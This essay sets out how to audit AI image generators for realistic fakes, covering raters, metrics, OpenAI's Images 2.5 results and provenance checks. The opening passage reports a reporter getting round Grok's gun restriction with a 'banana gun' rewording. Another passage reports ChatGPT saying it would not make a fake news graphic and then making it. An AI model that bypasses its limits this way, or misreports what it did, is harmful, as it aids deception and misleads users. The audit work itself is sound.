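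Audit results can go out of date within days. On 10 October 2025 Rubinson and Chomnalez asked Sora 2 for "Ukraine's wartime chief" and got videos of a man resembling Volodymyr Zelensky. On 15 and 16 October the same prompt failed on several user accounts. NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* reports that in August 2024 Grok drew people with guns on a Thursday but had stopped by Friday. The reporter got round the new restriction by asking for a "model gun" and accepting Grok's suggestion of a "banana gun" instead. Grok then drew realistic-looking guns, some of them with a banana.

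Auditors should record the date, the account and the exact product, and repeat the audit after each release. They should also keep some prompts secret, because publishing a test can change the answers to it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that some chatbots corrected their errors days later, often citing the charity's articles, which is good for users but makes the test harder to repeat.

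The app and the developer interface need separate tests, because the app shows what most people experience but sometimes only developers can see how a system rewrote a prompt. In an example from AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, DALL·E rewrote a prompt naming the politician Hannah Neumann so that it described an unnamed blonde politician.

### Having people judge the pictures

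The published methods for NewsGuard's tests of Sora 2 and Nano Banana Pro mention no independent raters. That is acceptable for checking whether a model drew a ballot thief on request. It is harder to tell whether people would take a picture of a fire engine for a record of something real, and someone who wrote the prompt can't judge that fairly.

Raters should know neither the prompt nor the model, and should see the generated pictures mixed with real photographs of similar scenes. The auditor shouldn't mention AI at first, because people look for flaws when they expect them. It is better to ask what each picture shows and whether the scene took place. Half of the raters could see the pictures with captions a sharer might add, such as "lovely to see this". Afterwards the auditor should tell all the raters which pictures were generated, so that the audit doesn't leave them with false impressions.

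Suspicious raters will reject real photographs too, so the auditor needs to correct for that:

pass rate = share of raters who take the generated picture as a record / share who take real photographs as records

If 60% accept the generated pictures and 80% accept the real ones, the pass rate is 0.75. Running each of the 600 requests five times produces 3,000 outputs. If three people judge each output for 20 seconds, the work takes 50 hours, which a university or newspaper could easily manage. For pictures of real institutions, it would help to add a few local residents as judges, since they might notice a wrong badge that strangers miss.

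A second panel should see the request, the user's true purpose and the response, and decide whether the user got something usable.

### Five measures

An auditor should report these separately, because a single score would let a strong result on one hide a failure on another.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Among requests where the panel ruled out a realistic picture, the share of outputs that raters take as records |
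| False blocks | Among legitimate requests, the share that the model refuses and, separately, the share that it weakens |
| Difference between groups | Among matched pairs, the share where the model is more cautious only with the first group, minus the share where it is more cautious only with the second |
| Clarity of explanation | The share of readers who can tell from the message alone what the model changed and why |
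| Survival of provenance signals | The share of files in which a checker still finds a signal after reposting |

In a test for differences between groups, the informative pairs are those in which the model treats the two requests differently. Suppose an auditor runs 200 pairs of scenes, one with a mosque and one with a church. The model restyles only the mosque picture in 12 pairs and only the church picture in three, and it treats the other 185 pairs alike, so the restyling rates differ by 4.5 percentage points. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 12 to three would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time if the model had no bias. The result deserves investigation but doesn't prove much on its own.

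Refusal messages in the 2024 test by Brewster and Rubinson varied in how well they explained the refusal. Midjourney returned "Prompt flagged by AI moderator" for all 11 requests it declined. DALL·E 3 gave longer explanations, but they weren't all clear. When the testers asked for an invented panel of judges, the message said that it couldn't misrepresent real events. When they asked for masked men stealing ballot boxes in Venezuela, the message mentioned violence and "sensitive situations", so a user wouldn't have learned that deception was a concern.

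The auditor also has to compare the message with the picture, because an auditor who grades only the text may record a refusal when the model made the image anyway. Notebookcheck reports that in one of CORRECTIV's runs, ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't help make a graphic that both looked like a real news brand and presented an unsupported claim as fact, but then made the graphic.

The auditor could test provenance signals on 100 pictures, checking each one as an original, a screenshot, a crop, and a copy that somebody has posted and saved again. The platform tests from 2025 measured whether viewers saw a label, which depends on the platform as well as the file. Checking the files directly would show which versions have lost the signal. Test accounts should be private so that the audit doesn't release new false records to the public.

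An audit should record deliberate watermark removal in a separate column. Rubinson and Chomnalez used a free online tool to remove Sora's visible watermark in about four minutes. Even when the watermark survives, a chatbot may not tell users that a video is AI-generated. When NewsGuard showed chatbots Sora videos that still had the visible watermark, Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 30% of the time and ChatGPT 7.5% of the time.

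### OpenAI's results for Images 2.5

Companies publish tests of their own, and OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 gives results for each policy area. In the political area, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture reaching the user was 1.06% for Images 2.0 and 0.35% for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models. That sounds like a two-thirds reduction. The percentages fit a set of 282 prompts, which gives these counts:

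| Political prompts | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 252 | 255 | 256 |
| Unsafe picture, blocked | 27 | 26 | 24 |
| Unsafe picture, shown | 3 | 1 | 2 |

So the number of failed pictures fell from three to one. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, as in the example of the mosque and the church. Suppose the four failures came from four different prompts. If both models were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as three to one, in either direction, would happen 62.5% of the time. To have a good chance of confirming a difference this small, an auditor would need about 2,200 prompts per model, assuming a separate set for each.

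OpenAI says that the new models generally do as well as Images 2.0 or better, and that minor regressions aren't statistically significant. But it also acknowledges that it found no significant difference in any area in how often unsafe pictures were shown, so the minor improvements aren't significant either. For example, Sunburst's 0.00% for extremism seems to come from only 39 prompts. A model that failed 7% of the time would have about a 6% chance of producing no failures in 39 prompts.

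The differences for hateful imagery are better supported. Images 2.0 drew a safe picture for 82.7% of prompts, compared with 87.7% for Sunburst and 89.5% for Flare. These differences were statistically significant, although OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The new models seem to draw fewer hateful pictures in the first place, so the filters have less to block.

The area closest to this subject covers religious figures and fabricated depictions of real people, among other things. It seems to have had about 914 prompts, and unsafe pictures got through 19 times with Images 2.0, 15 times with Sunburst and 14 times with Flare. Like the Images 2.0 results, these figures don't cover harmless scenes that people could later mistake for real.

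The card does not report how often the system blocks harmless pictures by mistake. It classifies the result of every prompt as a safe picture, an unsafe picture that the system blocked, or an unsafe picture that it showed, so it has no category for a harmless picture that the system blocked. Automated graders assigned the labels, and OpenAI says these graders may make errors.

A month after OpenAI released Images 2.5, NewsGuard reported its figure of 80% for what was presumably the same product. Both figures could be accurate. OpenAI used its own prompts and counted pictures that broke its policy, while NewsGuard counted pictures that illustrated a false claim. A picture can illustrate a false claim without breaking the policy, especially since OpenAI's public policy has no clause on fabricated events. An independent auditor could resolve much of the disagreement by running both sets of prompts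 and having the same raters judge all the pictures.

### What only a company can count

Test prompts cannot show how often people pass pictures off as real. The natural measure is the number of confirmed cases per million images generated. A case is confirmed when somebody has traced the picture to the generator and shown that a person presented it as real. Outsiders can find some of these cases. For example, Fakt Yoxla, a fact-checking site in Azerbaijan, describes how OpenAI's checker traced a circulating picture of a Hitler lookalike to OpenAI's tools. But only the company knows how many images it has made, what the user asked for, and which other pictures came from its models but have lost their marks.

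A company may also be able to link a circulating fake to its origin. OpenAI told Rubinson and Chomnalez that its internal search tools can trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". If it can do the same for still pictures, it could compare each confirmed fake with the original request. If the requester asked for an image for a slide and it later circulated as a news photo, that would suggest that someone else made the false claim. A few hundred such comparisons would give the first real estimate of how much passing off comes from recirculation, which determines how much a company can achieve by judging requesters' intent.

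Confirmed cases are only part of the total, since nobody fact-checks most pictures. With two separate lists of cases, an auditor can estimate how many both have missed:

estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both

Suppose that in one week fact-checkers confirm 60 fakes made with a company's tools, readers' notes on a social platform identify 50, and ten appear on both lists. The estimated total is 300 (60 × 50 ÷ 10), or 0.075 per million if the company's tools made 4 billion images that week. The true figure is probably higher, because widely shared fakes tend to appear on both lists, while one posted in a town group may appear on neither.

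Companies sometimes publish counts that outsiders can't interpret. In a study of image generators and politics, Greene et al. (2025) cite OpenAI's statement that it rejected over 250,000 requests to depict candidates on the two main tickets in the month before the 2024 American election. The number doesn't show how many requests got through, or how many of the rejected ones came from cartoonists and teachers.

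False blocks in everyday use are also hard to count from outside. If an auditor sent 2,000 ordinary requests and the model wrongly blocked none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At 4 billion images a week, with one request per image, that could mean up to about 6 million false blocks a week.

Outsiders can check a company's figures. To test its tracing tools, auditors could use ordinary accounts to make 500 pictures with its model, take screenshots of them, and mix the screenshots with 500 pictures from cameras and other generators. If the company recognised 400 of its own, it would be missing a fifth, and the auditors could raise its count of confirmed cases accordingly. They could also keep a private list of fakes that fact-checkers had traced to the company, then check how many were included in its published total.

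To measure false blocks, the auditors rather than the company should draw a random sample of refused and altered requests. If 30% of them were legitimate, and the company refused or altered 0.1% of all requests, its rate of false blocks would be 0.03%, or 1.2 million a week at the same volume. The raters would need the request and enough of the conversation to understand it, but not the user's name or account history. They could work on the company's premises so that no conversations leave the building, and users should be able to opt out of the sample. If many did, the auditors would have to report how many, because people with sensitive but legitimate requests might be the most likely to opt out.
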